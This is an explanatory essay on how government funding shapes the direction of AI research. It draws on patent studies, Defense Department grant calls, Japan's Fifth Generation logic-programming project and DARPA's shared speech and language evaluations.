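Agencies favor promising areas, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their funding. Myers's slides summarize a 2019 study of NIH by Azoulay, Li, Graff Zivin and Sampat that gets around this problem. Reviewers score each application, but NIH funds them by rank, so some areas receive windfalls that have little to do with their promise. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more industry patents, and firms did not patent less in other areas. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had meant to fund.

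The US Department of Energy gives small firms grants to invent particular things, and some states add a bonus of 25 to 100% for local winners. Myers and Lanahan used these bonuses to estimate the effect of extra money. *The Economics of Science*, an earlier set of slides (Myers 2023), reports that each extra $1 million produces about three patents worldwide. Only 37% closely match the topic the department asked for, while 40% match moderately and 23% weakly. One firm that won a grant to monitor contaminated ground now supplies companies that store heat in underground water.

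If AI research spreads in the same way, money for one paradigm could easily help another. A grant to make rule-based systems faster might produce software or hardware that is more useful for neural networks. This helps a funder who cares about progress in general, but it makes it harder to replace one paradigm with another.

The most direct evidence for AI comes from *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021), which uses 114,670 US AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019 to study how government funding affects the direction of technology. The paper notes that quantitative studies of this effect are very rare. The US government owned 929 of the patents, and another 3,597 acknowledged government funding.

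Counting how often later patents cite an invention can miss its long-run importance. Two patents from the 1980s, one from AT&T and one from IBM, covered hidden Markov models, a statistical method that transformed speech recognition. Each received fewer than 200 citations in 30 years. Iori and colleagues therefore traced chains of citations from the earliest inventions to the most recent ones, and counted how many chains pass through each patent:

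```
influence of a patent = chains leading to it × chains leading on from it
```

If three citation chains lead to a patent and four lead on from it, the patent scores 12 (3 × 4). A patent with few direct citations can still score highly if a patent that cites it becomes the basis for a whole field.

On this measure, patents with government backing scored on average 224% higher than other patents, or more than three times as high. The figure fell only to 196% after the economists allowed for much government money going to universities. Their estimates imply that the advantage was nearly sevenfold for patents at the start of the citation chains and shrank to nothing about 30 steps later, as private companies took over. This fits the idea from Arthur's model that early money has the most influence.

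But it doesn't follow that the government changed the direction of AI. Agencies may have picked areas where many later inventions were likely anyway. Iori and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing similar patents and using other statistical methods, and their general results held. The larger difficulty is that when later inventors built on a patent at the center of many chains, we can't tell what they would have built on without it. The study is good evidence that public money was behind unusually influential inventions, which counts as progress, but it doesn't settle whether there was displacement.

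### Who leads whom in AI

Funders often get their ideas from the researchers they hope to influence, although these studies treat the funder as choosing the direction. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined this relationship using 7,187 documents from US Department of Defense grant calls between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search and group the documents, then read selected series of calls closely to see how the wording changed.

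The department mostly followed academic research in its choice of methods, with particular AI techniques appearing in its calls shortly after they became prominent in the field. In the late 2000s the calls often drew on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. Around 2012 network science and big data replaced it. In one social science program, a phrase about how people form beliefs even became "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm.

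According to the study, the department's funding calls generally treated deep learning as unsuitable for military problems until about 2020. One from 2018 described its "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it at all. Deep learning was taking over the field, and it kept spreading even though a large funder refused to pay for it in part of its program. By 2024, one of the department's fellowship programs was stressing the importance of AI even in its descriptions of mathematics, neuroscience and materials science.

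This is fairly strong evidence that a funder's disapproval can't stop an approach that has other backers. It is weaker evidence about what the department could have done with a determined effort, since the ban applied only to some calls, and a 2017 call had explicitly asked for deep learning.

DARPA also kept asking for an alternative. In 2010 it wanted a camera that could recognize actions, such as a person leaving a building, by combining patterns learned from video with symbolic knowledge. The camera was supposed to explain its reasoning by showing the relevant footage. In 2022, through another program, DARPA again asked for systems that could learn symbolic representations, this time with help from a human analyst. Widder and colleagues describe research on such hybrids as niche but persistent. DARPA's money may have helped sustain it, but had not made it mainstream by 2022.

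The department had more say over what the research was for. One of its fellowships invites ambitious research with no application in mind, then requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. Other calls for basic research mention targeting artillery or connecting soldiers' brains to AI systems. Widder and colleagues conclude that agencies and researchers enlist each other, with researchers supplying methods for problems the military provides.

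Grant calls show what an agency asked for, and comparing their dates with academic trends shows whether the agency or researchers moved first. Neither shows who won the money or whether the winners did anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. Some universities certainly have reason to respond to these calls. Carnegie Mellon, for example, gets 42% of its research funding from the department.

### What carries over from medicine to AI

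Industry's role in AI is the biggest reason not to apply Myers's figures directly. The two groups of patents that Iori and colleagues linked to the government make up at most 4% of their sample. That share understates the government's role because it excludes patents that only built on publicly funded research. But the leading patent owners were all companies. IBM, AT&T and their Japanese rivals led first, then Microsoft, and in the 2010s Google, Amazon, Apple, Samsung and Intel. From 2000 on, the main chains of invention converged on a few large technology companies. Patents are an imperfect guide to research that mostly appears as papers and software, and this sample ends in 2019. Still, it shows that private companies dominated AI invention well before today's language models.

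Funders also compete with companies for researchers. In Myers's model, a scientist who ignores a targeted call can enter the open competition or not apply, and the value of those alternatives stays the same. An AI researcher can also take a job in industry, which becomes more attractive whenever companies raise salaries. A larger research grant does little to match those salaries, because most of the money goes to running a laboratory, not to the professor's income.

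Universities can still attract researchers by offering them the chance to do science. In a model by the economist Scott Stern, described in Myers's slides, scientists value that chance as well as their wages, so they will accept lower pay for a job that offers it. But this advantage shrinks if a company lets its staff do research too, and it may disappear if the most interesting experiments are only possible on the company's computers.

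One reason to think equipment influences what researchers study more in AI than in medicine is that even a much larger grant may not cover the computing an AI experiment needs. Myers estimates that raising a grant from $300,000 to $1.2 million a year would be enough to get a medical scientist to take up a slightly different project. The same increase wouldn't let an AI researcher run an experiment that needs $5 million of computing. Free time on a large enough machine might make that experiment possible, even with no increase in the grant.

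In other ways, AI researchers may be easier to move. A medical laboratory can have several instruments that cost more than $100,000 each and suit only some kinds of work. A researcher who trains neural networks to recognize images can use the same processors, and much of the same software, to study what happens inside them. Moving from neural networks to logic programming would be a much larger change, and Myers's data don't show what it would cost. His fourfold price is for moving between two vaccine projects in monkeys. If the price keeps rising as the new work differs more from the old, a funder would struggle to pay established researchers to change paradigms, and would do better to recruit students who have no specialty to give up.

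Yet researchers did change paradigms in large numbers after 2012, when deep learning began to crowd out other subjects, even while parts of the Defense Department were refusing to fund it. So even if a grant doesn't justify the effort of switching, the rewards of joining an approach that is visibly working may. Researchers who switched could expect better results, more citations and good jobs, and no targeted funding call offered all of that.

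Such a rush can leave too few people working on the alternatives. Myers's slides include a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu with two technologies, one that people want now and one they may want later. A scientist who improves the second will probably earn nothing from it, because someone else is likely to surpass the improvement before people want the technology. Scientists therefore neglect it, especially when competition is strong, even though society would benefit from the next scientist starting with a better version. Switching costs partly correct this by keeping some people in unfashionable fields, which Myers calls great if the field later becomes valuable.

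The economist Samuel Kortum pointed out that scientists also learn from others working on the same thing, so spreading them across more approaches slows each one down. A funder who pays for an unpopular kind of AI guards against the popular kind disappointing, but slows progress on the approach that most researchers currently think is best.

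## Japan's Fifth Generation project and logic programming

The funders in Myers's studies asked scientists to change the direction of their research slightly. In April 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) went much further by choosing a complete architecture for AI and paying people to build all of it. Its Fifth Generation project combined logic programming with a computer that had about 1,000 processors working at the same time. The project is the clearest example of what happens when a state picks a particular kind of AI.

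### Why MITI chose logic

By the late 1970s Japanese computer makers had nearly caught up with American ones, so MITI no longer had an obvious target. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leaders, which says that planners of Japan's national projects were discussing a move from catching up to original research, with all its risks. Japan also wanted to answer the complaint that it only copied foreign technology. Between 1979 and 1981 a committee held well over 100 meetings. It discussed database machines, workstations and scientific supercomputers, among other things, and settled on parallel computers that draw conclusions from stored knowledge.

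The planners chose a logic programming language as the interface between hardware and software, so engineers would design machines to run it and programmers would write the software in it. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, welcomed the choice in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, arguing that logic programming suited databases and software specification as well as AI. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, considered it extremely well suited to human language. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), he named machine translation as a typical use for the new computers.

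Logic also seemed a natural match for parallel hardware. The grandparent rule lists the conditions that must hold but doesn't set the order for checking them, so in principle different processors can check them at the same time. Carl Hewitt, a critic of logic programming, writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that MITI also hoped logic programming would let Japan leapfrog American companies, since most work on it was being done outside the United States.

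### How ICOT worked

MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the project. Eight electronics companies lent it researchers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) counts 50 researchers at ICOT in 1985, about 100 by the end of 1990, and 184 over the first ten years, all of them under 35. ICOT spent much of its budget on research contracts with the same companies.

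*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment from 1982 to 1992 at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. Spending rose from under ¥3 billion a year in the first three years to about ¥7 billion a year between 1989 and 1991. That was a lot for a laboratory of 100 people, but less than 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications equipment makers spent on research.

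MITI had expected the companies to match its money, but they contributed only people, and the government paid for those too. In most of MITI's earlier computer projects, companies had worked in their own laboratories and kept their work secret from each other. They were more relaxed about sharing a building at ICOT, probably because the research was so far from any product. For the same reason, they had little to gain from the research. Ray cites the business scholar Michael Cusumano's finding that only the company building the hardware showed any enthusiasm.

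### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT, the project's research institute, began with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, which came from Europe. Prolog answers questions by trying possibilities in turn. Suppose Ann has two children, Ben and Dan, and a user asks whether she is the grandparent of Dan's daughter Eve. Prolog checks Ben first and, because he is not Eve's parent, goes back and checks Dan. ICOT built a workstation called PSI to run an extended version of Prolog, and wrote its operating system in the same language.

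Furukawa recalled that Prolog's weakness was that it couldn't express several activities going on at once, which a parallel machine needs. An operating system has to handle keyboards, disks and many programs together, and it can't go back and try something else after it has printed a page. ICOT's researchers therefore turned to logic languages that never go back, designed by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in Britain and by the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro. Kazunori Ueda, a researcher on the project, then designed a simpler language of this type, Guarded Horn Clauses. It became the core of KL1, the language ICOT used for most of its later software.

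Two rules in a notation like KL1's show how these languages work. They find the larger of two numbers:

```
larger(X, Y, Z) :- X >= Y | Z = X.
larger(X, Y, Z) :- X < Y  | Z = Y.
```

The condition before the upright bar is the guard. The computer tests the guards, picks a rule whose guard holds and permanently discards the other, which is why programmers call this "committed choice". If another processor is still working out X, the computer can't test either guard yet, so this part of the program waits until X arrives. The programmer doesn't have to write separate instructions to coordinate the processors.

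In exchange, KL1 gave up Prolog's automatic search. If a programmer turned the facts about Ann's children directly into KL1 rules, the computer might commit to Ben, find that he is not Eve's parent, and fail, although the right answer is yes. To avoid this, the programmer has to spell out the search, for example by listing Ann's children and checking each one. KL1 programs are also harder to check, because a failure can mean that the program committed to the wrong rule, whereas a failed search in the Prolog version means that the facts don't contain an answer.

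According to Ueda's *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018), ICOT made the change because it wanted the new machine to be general-purpose as well as based on logic programming, the project's "central working hypothesis". The machine's language therefore had to express many kinds of parallel algorithm and a full operating system. ICOT kept its hypothesis by redefining logic programming, and moved away from the automatic reasoning that had made logic attractive for AI.

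### The parallel inference machines

The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one use of a rule or fact. Answering the original question about Ann and Cara takes three inferences, because it uses the grandparent rule and two facts about parents. A typical workstation of the early 1980s could perform about 100,000 inferences per second. ICOT aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion, on a machine with 1,000 processors.

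ICOT first made a trial machine by connecting processors from its PSI workstations, and then built five models of what it called a parallel inference machine, or PIM. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives their maximum sizes. The largest, PIM/p, could have 512 processors, about half the number in the plan. Two others could have 256 each, and two small experimental models had 16 each. According to Ray, the three biggest machines shown at ICOT's international conference in June 1992 had 256 processors each.

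The speeds reached the target range. According to *What is PIM?*, an ICOT description, each processor in the two main models performed 300,000 to 600,000 steps a second on a standard test that joins lists, and a full PIM/p would reach about 250 million. The American computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe give a measured speed of 150 million in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), about what 256 processors would produce at 600,000 each. Parallel processing also worked on harder problems. ICOT's theorem prover, which searches for mathematical proofs, ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one.

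These are real engineering results, but how fast a machine joins lists is a poor measure of its intelligence. A machine that applies 150 million rules a second still needs someone to supply the right rules. MYCIN's builders would still have had to collect theirs, even with faster inference.

### What people expected and what ICOT delivered

ICOT wrote an operating system for these machines, PIMOS, in about 133,000 lines of KL1. On top of PIMOS, researchers built a database system, the theorem prover, and programs for legal reasoning, chip design and genetics. Feigenbaum and Shrobe called the KL1 system excellent, but added that the applications were only demonstrations, and nobody put them to regular use.

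The public had expected much more. Ray describes the planned computers as machines that would understand spoken instructions, imitate human reasoning and explain how they reached their conclusions. Planners also hoped they would make office workers and programmers more productive. The promise of explanations makes this one of the few large attempts to build legible AI, although MITI's motives had nothing to do with safety. No PIM came close to doing all this, but Mark Stickel, an American researcher who reviewed the project, pointed out in *Report on ICOT* (1992) that nobody else had solved "the AI problem" either.

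In June 1992 MITI offered ICOT's software free to anyone, but few people could use it because most of it needed a PSI or a PIM. According to Furukawa, a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning the language but could not run ICOT's large programs. From 1993 to 1995 a smaller follow-on project moved KL1 to standard machines, starting with a version meant to run ten times faster than the old one. PIM/p and PIM/m ended up in Tokyo's National Science Museum, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

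### The verdicts of 1992

MITI invited foreign researchers to evaluate the project that summer, and most of their reports were favorable. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged it an "outstanding success" and found that all its main hypotheses had held up. Sten-Åke Tärnlund, a Swedish logic programming researcher, also called it an "outstanding success" in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called it a major success.

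These reviewers came from the field they were reviewing. Bibel had known the project's leaders since 1979, had lectured at its opening conference and had spent two weeks at ICOT. Tärnlund thanked its members for the chance to work with them. Shapiro's own language had helped to inspire KL1. Shapiro (1992) compared the atmosphere at the evaluation workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" praising the project one after another and urging the ministry to extend ICOT's life.

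The reviewers' reports still have value, because few other people knew enough to judge an operating system written in KL1. But their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise, because they had reason to hold criticism back. Shapiro reported that the project's supporters had hoped it would prove beyond doubt within ten years that logic programming was superior. ICOT had shown that the approach was practical, but not that it was better. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Clark (1992) believed several of ICOT's claims for KL1 but warned that people outside Japan considered them unproven. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) noted that most foreign reviewers praised the project's vision and saw its uncompetitive hardware as the main failure.

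The press was much harsher. In a story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the New York Times said on June 5, 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close", had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Fuchi told the paper that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had failed to achieve its grand goals.

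Part of the disagreement is about what MITI was trying to do. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that improving Japan's competitiveness was never the goal, and that the project succeeded as basic research for the international community. Furukawa's account of the planning partly supports them. But Shapiro, who had visited ICOT in 1982, recorded the project's ultimate goal as systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade. By that standard, a set of demonstrations was a disappointment, even if the project was never meant to make a profit.

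Ueda's retrospective, subtitled "The hard-won lessons of the Fifth Generation Computer project", focuses on KL1 and how its ideas developed afterwards. This is probably the fairest place to look for the project's technical legacy, which lies more in programming languages than in AI. But Ueda designed the language on which KL1 is based, so this too is an insider's account.

### Why nobody bought it

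The simplest explanation for the project's failure, that MITI backed the wrong paradigm, is probably incomplete. Deep learning eventually won, and by 1992 critics were already complaining that neural networks were outside ICOT's plan. Treleaven replied that the planners had no alternative to logic in 1982, because neural networks were "a good seven years away". That is a little generous to the planners, since the paper by Rumelhart and colleagues on training networks appeared in 1986, when the project had more than six years left to run. But even a switch in 1986 would probably not have given MITI a commercial success by 1992, because deep learning's breakthrough came two decades later, on hardware that didn't yet exist.

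In the early 1990s Japanese companies were buying symbolic AI, in the form of programs made of readable rules, but not the programs ICOT was making. In Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S*, Feigenbaum described how Sekisui Heim, a maker of prefabricated houses, had invested about $3.5 million in expert systems and estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. Hitachi and Fujitsu, both members of ICOT, were supplying expert-system software and support to other companies. Sutton's argument may explain why logic programming did not win in the long run, but the project's commercial failure needs another explanation.

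Hewitt makes a narrower technical criticism, that ICOT had trouble writing logical rules for access to shared records. Many programs can safely read a record at the same time, but a program that changes it must have it to itself. The difficulty may have been real, but it didn't stop ICOT from writing a complete parallel operating system in KL1.

The special hardware did more damage. Ordinary processors improved quickly because so many people bought them, and ICOT had to keep pace using designs that hardly anyone else used. Some speakers at the 1992 workshop thought spending so much on hardware had been a mistake, and Shapiro reported general agreement that tying the software to ICOT's own machines had reduced its influence. KL1 never became a mainstream language even after it ran on standard computers, which suggests that hardware was not the only problem. This evidence is weak, because by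 then the project had ended and most of the excitement had faded.

Another explanation is that MITI fixed its goals too early. A March 1992 article in *Nature*, quoted by Ray, blamed rigid bureaucracy, saying that MITI had no choice but to continue because it had told the Ministry of Finance it would build a machine with 1,000 processors. This explanation is easy to overstate, because ICOT changed its programming language partway through and negotiated a new budget every year. But it could not abandon logic programming altogether. MITI seems to have drawn this lesson itself, since it planned to try several research strategies in its next big program, Real World Computing, before choosing between them.

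The lack of buyers best explains the project's outcome. Feigenbaum and Shrobe attribute the companies' disenchantment to a lack of useful applications and to a programming language outside the mainstream. Shapiro thought the applications were disappointing because ICOT's own staff had developed them in an artificial setting. He thought people who needed the programs should have written them. Ray reports that by 1992 NEC would not let its logo appear on the equipment it had supplied for ICOT's exhibition. NEC had sold one system from the project, for scheduling airline crews, but it used conventional technology from the project's first phase.

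An earlier MITI project had no such problem. From 1976 to 1980, five Japanese companies worked on improving the manufacture of computer chips. The project cost ¥72 billion, of which the government paid ¥30 billion. The companies already wanted better chips, could see how to sell them, and put in more than half the money. By 1980 Japanese companies led the world in this technology. But the political scientist Daniel Okimoto, whom Ray quotes, thought they would probably have made the same advances without the project, but later.

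Public money makes the most difference to research that companies would not have paid for, but finding buyers for the results of that research is also hardest. The US Navy avoided this problem because it was the customer for its own reactors, whereas MITI had no large use for the inference machines it paid for.

### Progress without displacement

The project put 184 young researchers to work on logic programming, at least while the funding lasted. Their companies assigned them to it, so they may not have chosen the subject. Recruiting people under 35 was a sensible way to avoid the high cost of moving established scientists into a new field. It also suited Japan, where researchers rarely changed employers. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that temporary transfers to ICOT dealt well with this low mobility and helped knowledge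 spread, but doubted whether the project could be a model for others. Tick thought that an unusually high share of the staff earned doctorates, and several became professors at major Japanese universities.

It is harder to say whether the researchers would have stayed with logic if MITI had changed its mind. Treleaven said the plans for Real World Computing were almost identical to the Fifth Generation plans, with "Neural Networks" in place of "Logic". If so, the ministry kept planning in the same way even as it changed which paradigm it supported.

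The project's strongest claim is that it advanced logic programming. ICOT can't take all the credit for the ideas, because Clark and Gregory had already worked on concurrent logic languages and Shapiro was developing his own. But it's hard to imagine who else would have paid for five experimental machines and an operating system for them. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) credits the project with a significant line of research into concurrent logic languages and with valuable expertise in parallel computing. This research continues on a small scale. Shapiro's *GLP* (2026) presents a new concurrent logic language for AI, more than four decades after his visit to ICOT.

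Adoption was slight. Logic programming did not replace expert systems in the 1980s or hold off neural networks later. ICOT's version never had a large lead outside the project, so this is not a case of a funder creating a lead and then losing it.

One possible reason, based on Arthur's model, is that MITI subsidized the people building the technology, whereas the subsidy in the model goes to users. Hardly anyone outside ICOT could become a user, because the software ran properly only on ICOT's machines. In 1992 Shapiro proposed about 50 research grants of ¥10 million a year for outside groups that wanted to apply the system to their own problems. The total, ¥500 million a year, was about 7% of the project's annual spending in its final stage. Nobody knows whether such grants would have worked in 1985, but they would have been an inexpensive way to find out whether anyone wanted the system.

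### The programs that Japan provoked

The project probably influenced other governments more than it influenced computer buyers. Its announcement in 1981 alarmed officials and companies in the West, who had watched Japan catch up in chips and feared it would now lead in AI. Ray cites a count of about 20 national programs that followed.

British officials considered working with Japan, but academics worried that ideas would flow only one way. One of them, the AI researcher Donald Michie, reportedly compared the prospect to "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner". Britain responded to Japan's project with the Alvey Programme, which began in 1983 and spent £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government. The programme supported about 200 joint projects between companies and universities.

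Alvey's evaluators, who included Ray, found that the program largely met its research targets and built lasting links between British companies and universities. Its founders had also hoped to make the industry more competitive, but it did not. British companies lost market share while the program was running, and some of the largest passed into foreign ownership. Many projects also started late because the partners had to agree on who would own the results before the government released any money.

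The European Community's program, ESPRIT, began in 1984 and covered chips, software engineering, automated manufacturing, and computer systems for offices and homes. Like Alvey, it spread its money widely, so neither program provides much evidence about whether a funder can choose a paradigm. Treleaven thought the programs mainly changed how research was organized. Before the Japanese project, companies and universities in Europe had little contact, especially across borders. By 1992, his own university in London was working more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Some of this might have happened anyway, because European governments had begun debating support for their electronics industries in the late 1970s.

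American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in 1982. It began work in Austin, Texas, in 1984, after changes to US antitrust law that let competitors do research together. In Munich, the computer makers ICL, Bull and Siemens started a center about half the size of ICOT without government money. Both were more flexible than ICOT. MCC restructured in the late 1980s to produce more results its members could use quickly, and the Munich center chose modest projects its owners wanted. Ray credits this flexibility for MCC's survival, but neither organization turned AI toward a new paradigm.

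## How DARPA's shared tests changed speech and language research

DARPA's work on speech and language is the strongest case that a funder can change which approach to AI wins. In the mid-1980s, DARPA began giving competing research groups the same task and data, and had a neutral agency score the results. Within about 15 years, statistical learning, which fits a model's parameters to data, had largely replaced hand-written rules in both fields. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA with using its authority and money to make shared tests the norm, and so helping to move AI from symbolic methods to machine learning. But IBM had been developing statistical speech recognition with its own money since the early 1970s, so the statistical approach might have won without DARPA.

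### How speech research lost its funding

The tests were partly a response to two attacks by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 he chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed US government spending on machine translation. The committee saw little prospect of useful machine translation any time soon, and wanted the money to go toward realistic, short-range goals. American funders lost interest. The field's professional society dropped "machine translation" from its name in 1968, when it became the Association for Computational Linguistics (Church and Liberman, 2021, *The Future of Computational Linguistics*).

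Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to a scientific journal in 1969. According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), he wanted all research on it suspended. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and called the typical researcher a mad inventor or an untrustworthy engineer. More seriously, he thought a machine would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language to take dictation on any subject. He also called the work "an experience, not an experiment", because researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons and nobody learned anything from them.

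DARPA's speech understanding program, which began in 1971, tried to give machines the knowledge of language they had lacked. Earlier machines matched sounds against stored templates, and programs with explicit rules about words, grammar and meaning replaced them, according to Green's (2026) review of Xiaochang Li's history *Divination Engines*. Lawrence Roberts had wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers settled on 1,000. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, gives the accuracy target as less than 10% semantic error, meaning mistakes about what the speaker meant.

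The program did much less about Pierce's complaint that the field ran no real experiments. After five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and the research company BBN demonstrated one, but nobody tested a fourth, which two other contractors had jointly built. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but a dispute over how to test it led some DARPA managers to decide that the program had failed. Although the program was devoted to linguistic knowledge, the National Research Council notes that HARPY's predecessor was DRAGON, a statistical system that James Baker developed at Carnegie Mellon.

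Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, blames Pierce for the funding drought that followed, which he dates from 1975 to 1986. Pierce can't be the whole explanation, because DARPA started its five-year speech program two years after his letter. The disputed tests were a more immediate cause.

The 1986 date also needs explaining, because DARPA resumed large-scale speech funding in 1984 under Strategic Computing, its broad AI program of the 1980s. *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986), the proceedings of a DARPA workshop that February, covers work since September 1985, so contractors had started before 1986. The dates are consistent if DARPA issued the first new contracts in 1984 and began a program organized around testing in 1986. From 1987 on, DARPA ran most of its speech and language research this way.

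### A fixed task, shared data and a neutral scorer

Charles Wayne, the DARPA program manager behind the new approach, wanted to protect the agency from what Pierce had called glamour and deceit. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) say they believe no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time.

DARPA and its contractors first agreed on a task and a way of scoring it. Every group then received the same training data, such as recordings with correct transcripts. The National Bureau of Standards, which had no system of its own in the contest, tested the groups on recordings they had not heard before and scored their results the same way. The researchers then met to compare methods before preparing for the next round.

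Wayne's contribution was to build a large, long-running funding program around shared tests, which already existed. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* traces such tests to the late 1950s, though they lapsed in the 1970s, and researchers working on document search had used them since the 1960s.

Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* describes the work as it stood in 1991. One speech test, Resource Management, used queries and commands that people read aloud. Another, the Air Travel Information System, used spontaneous requests about flights, which researchers collected by having people talk to a simulated computer system that seemed real. DARPA funded ten groups to work on spoken language, and AT&T took part in the tests without DARPA money. For written language, programs read Navy messages,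 and later news reports, and filled in database entries about the events described. DARPA was just starting to work on machine translation, 25 years after the ALPAC report.

The standard measure for speech recognition was the word error rate:

```
word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken
```

Suppose someone says "show me all the morning flights from Dallas to Boston" and the computer prints "show me all morning flights from Dallas to the Austin". It has dropped one "the", added another in the wrong place and replaced "Boston" with "Austin". That makes three errors in ten spoken words, an error rate of 30%.

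DARPA introduced a harder test when an old one became too easy, so error rates didn't fall steadily from year to year. By the mid-1990s the best systems got about 4% of words wrong on the Resource Management test and about 7% on business news read aloud. On Switchboard, a collection of ordinary telephone conversations, they got about 43% wrong, compared with about 4% for human listeners. By 2016 Microsoft had reduced the error rate for computers on Switchboard to about 6%. Church and Hestness note that several companies' results on Switchboard are now within the range of disagreement between people.

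### How a neutral test favored statistics

Nothing in the rules required a statistical method, but the tests rewarded one. Speech is full of sounds that could be more than one word, so a recognizer has to guess, and it makes the fewest mistakes on average by choosing whatever is most probable. A simple statistical recognizer combines two estimates:

```
score of a word = how well it fits the sound × how likely it is after the previous words
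```

A caller might mumble the last word of "flights to Boston" so that the sound fits "Austin" slightly better (0.5) than "Boston" (0.4). But in the training transcripts, "Boston" follows "flights to" 30 times in 1,000, and "Austin" only 5 times. Multiplying the sound score by this frequency gives 0.0025 for Austin (0.5 × 0.005) and 0.012 for Boston (0.4 × 0.03), so the computer correctly chooses Boston. A grammar written by a linguist would allow both cities and give no reason to prefer either. The linguist could add a rule favoring Boston, but would need a huge number of such rules, while a computer can get the same information by counting.

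Programs that learn from examples need data, which had been hard to get. Green reports that in the 1970s IBM had too little computer-readable text to train its models properly. DARPA's program paid for recordings and transcripts and gave the same ones to every group. But a thousand transcribed sentences improve a program that learns from examples much more than they help someone writing rules by hand, so in Arthur's model of competing technologies, the shared data would be a subsidy for the learning approach.

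The training and test data also came from the same source, so word frequencies in one were a good guide to those in the other. Outside the test, callers may ask for things that never came up in the training data, and a general rule may then work better than word frequencies.

Frequent scoring probably helped statistical methods too. Researchers who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. A computer can do much of the work of improving a program that consists of thousands of adjustable numbers. With a rule-based program, a person has to find the rule that caused a mistake, then check that changing it doesn't cause new ones.

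In a passage that Green quotes, Li goes further and argues that statistical language programs had an advantage less because they worked best than because people could test them most effectively. This argument is more convincing for written language than for speech, because the Bakers' statistical speech recognizer was already outperforming its rivals in the early 1970s, long before Wayne's tests.

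### How far the field moved

Church and Liberman recall that very few papers at the main computational linguistics conferences were statistical in 1990, and that nearly all were ten years later. According to Church and Hestness, it was unusual for a paper to include an evaluation in the early 1990s, but this had become the norm a decade later.

Researchers' careers link this change to DARPA's tests. Between 1989 and 1994, many researchers moved into the topics DARPA was testing, and some of them then moved to statistical methods. When that round of tests ended, the field mostly stopped publishing on those topics and many speech researchers stopped coming to its conferences, but the statistical methods remained in use. By this measure, DARPA's influence on methods lasted longer than its influence on topics.

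The contractors changed their methods as well. SRI took part in the 1970s program, in which most groups relied on linguistic knowledge. By 1989, according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, SRI researchers were building such knowledge into hidden Markov models, the statistical method that IBM had helped establish.

Kenneth Church, one of the researchers who brought statistics back into the field, thinks the tests also broke some bad habits. In the boom years of the 1970s, researchers would tell funders they had solved the last problem, then ask for money to solve a harder one. Before Church published a program in 1988 that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him that this problem and the rest of grammar were already solved. Reviewers also tended to favor papers from their own school of thought. A good score was harder to dismiss, which must have helped people whose methods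 were unpopular.

Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, puts more weight on the communities that formed around the tests. He argues that research on speech and language was central to AI's move from human-written rules to machine learning, and that getting people in different organizations and countries to work on common tasks was a critical part of this. The speech evaluations attracted AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, and many groups came to value taking part enough to join without funding.

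Some speech researchers disliked the program and compared it to being back in first grade, with someone telling them exactly what to do and then testing them over and over. Engineers who agreed with Pierce thought the task was impossible and doubted that measurement would change that. Others regretted the loss of freedom. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with language researchers, including senior academics who remember DARPA's earlier funding as "patient money" that came without required results. One of them says that DARPA used to pay for crazy ideas that might be a breakthrough, but that under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, the attitude was "show me the metrics".

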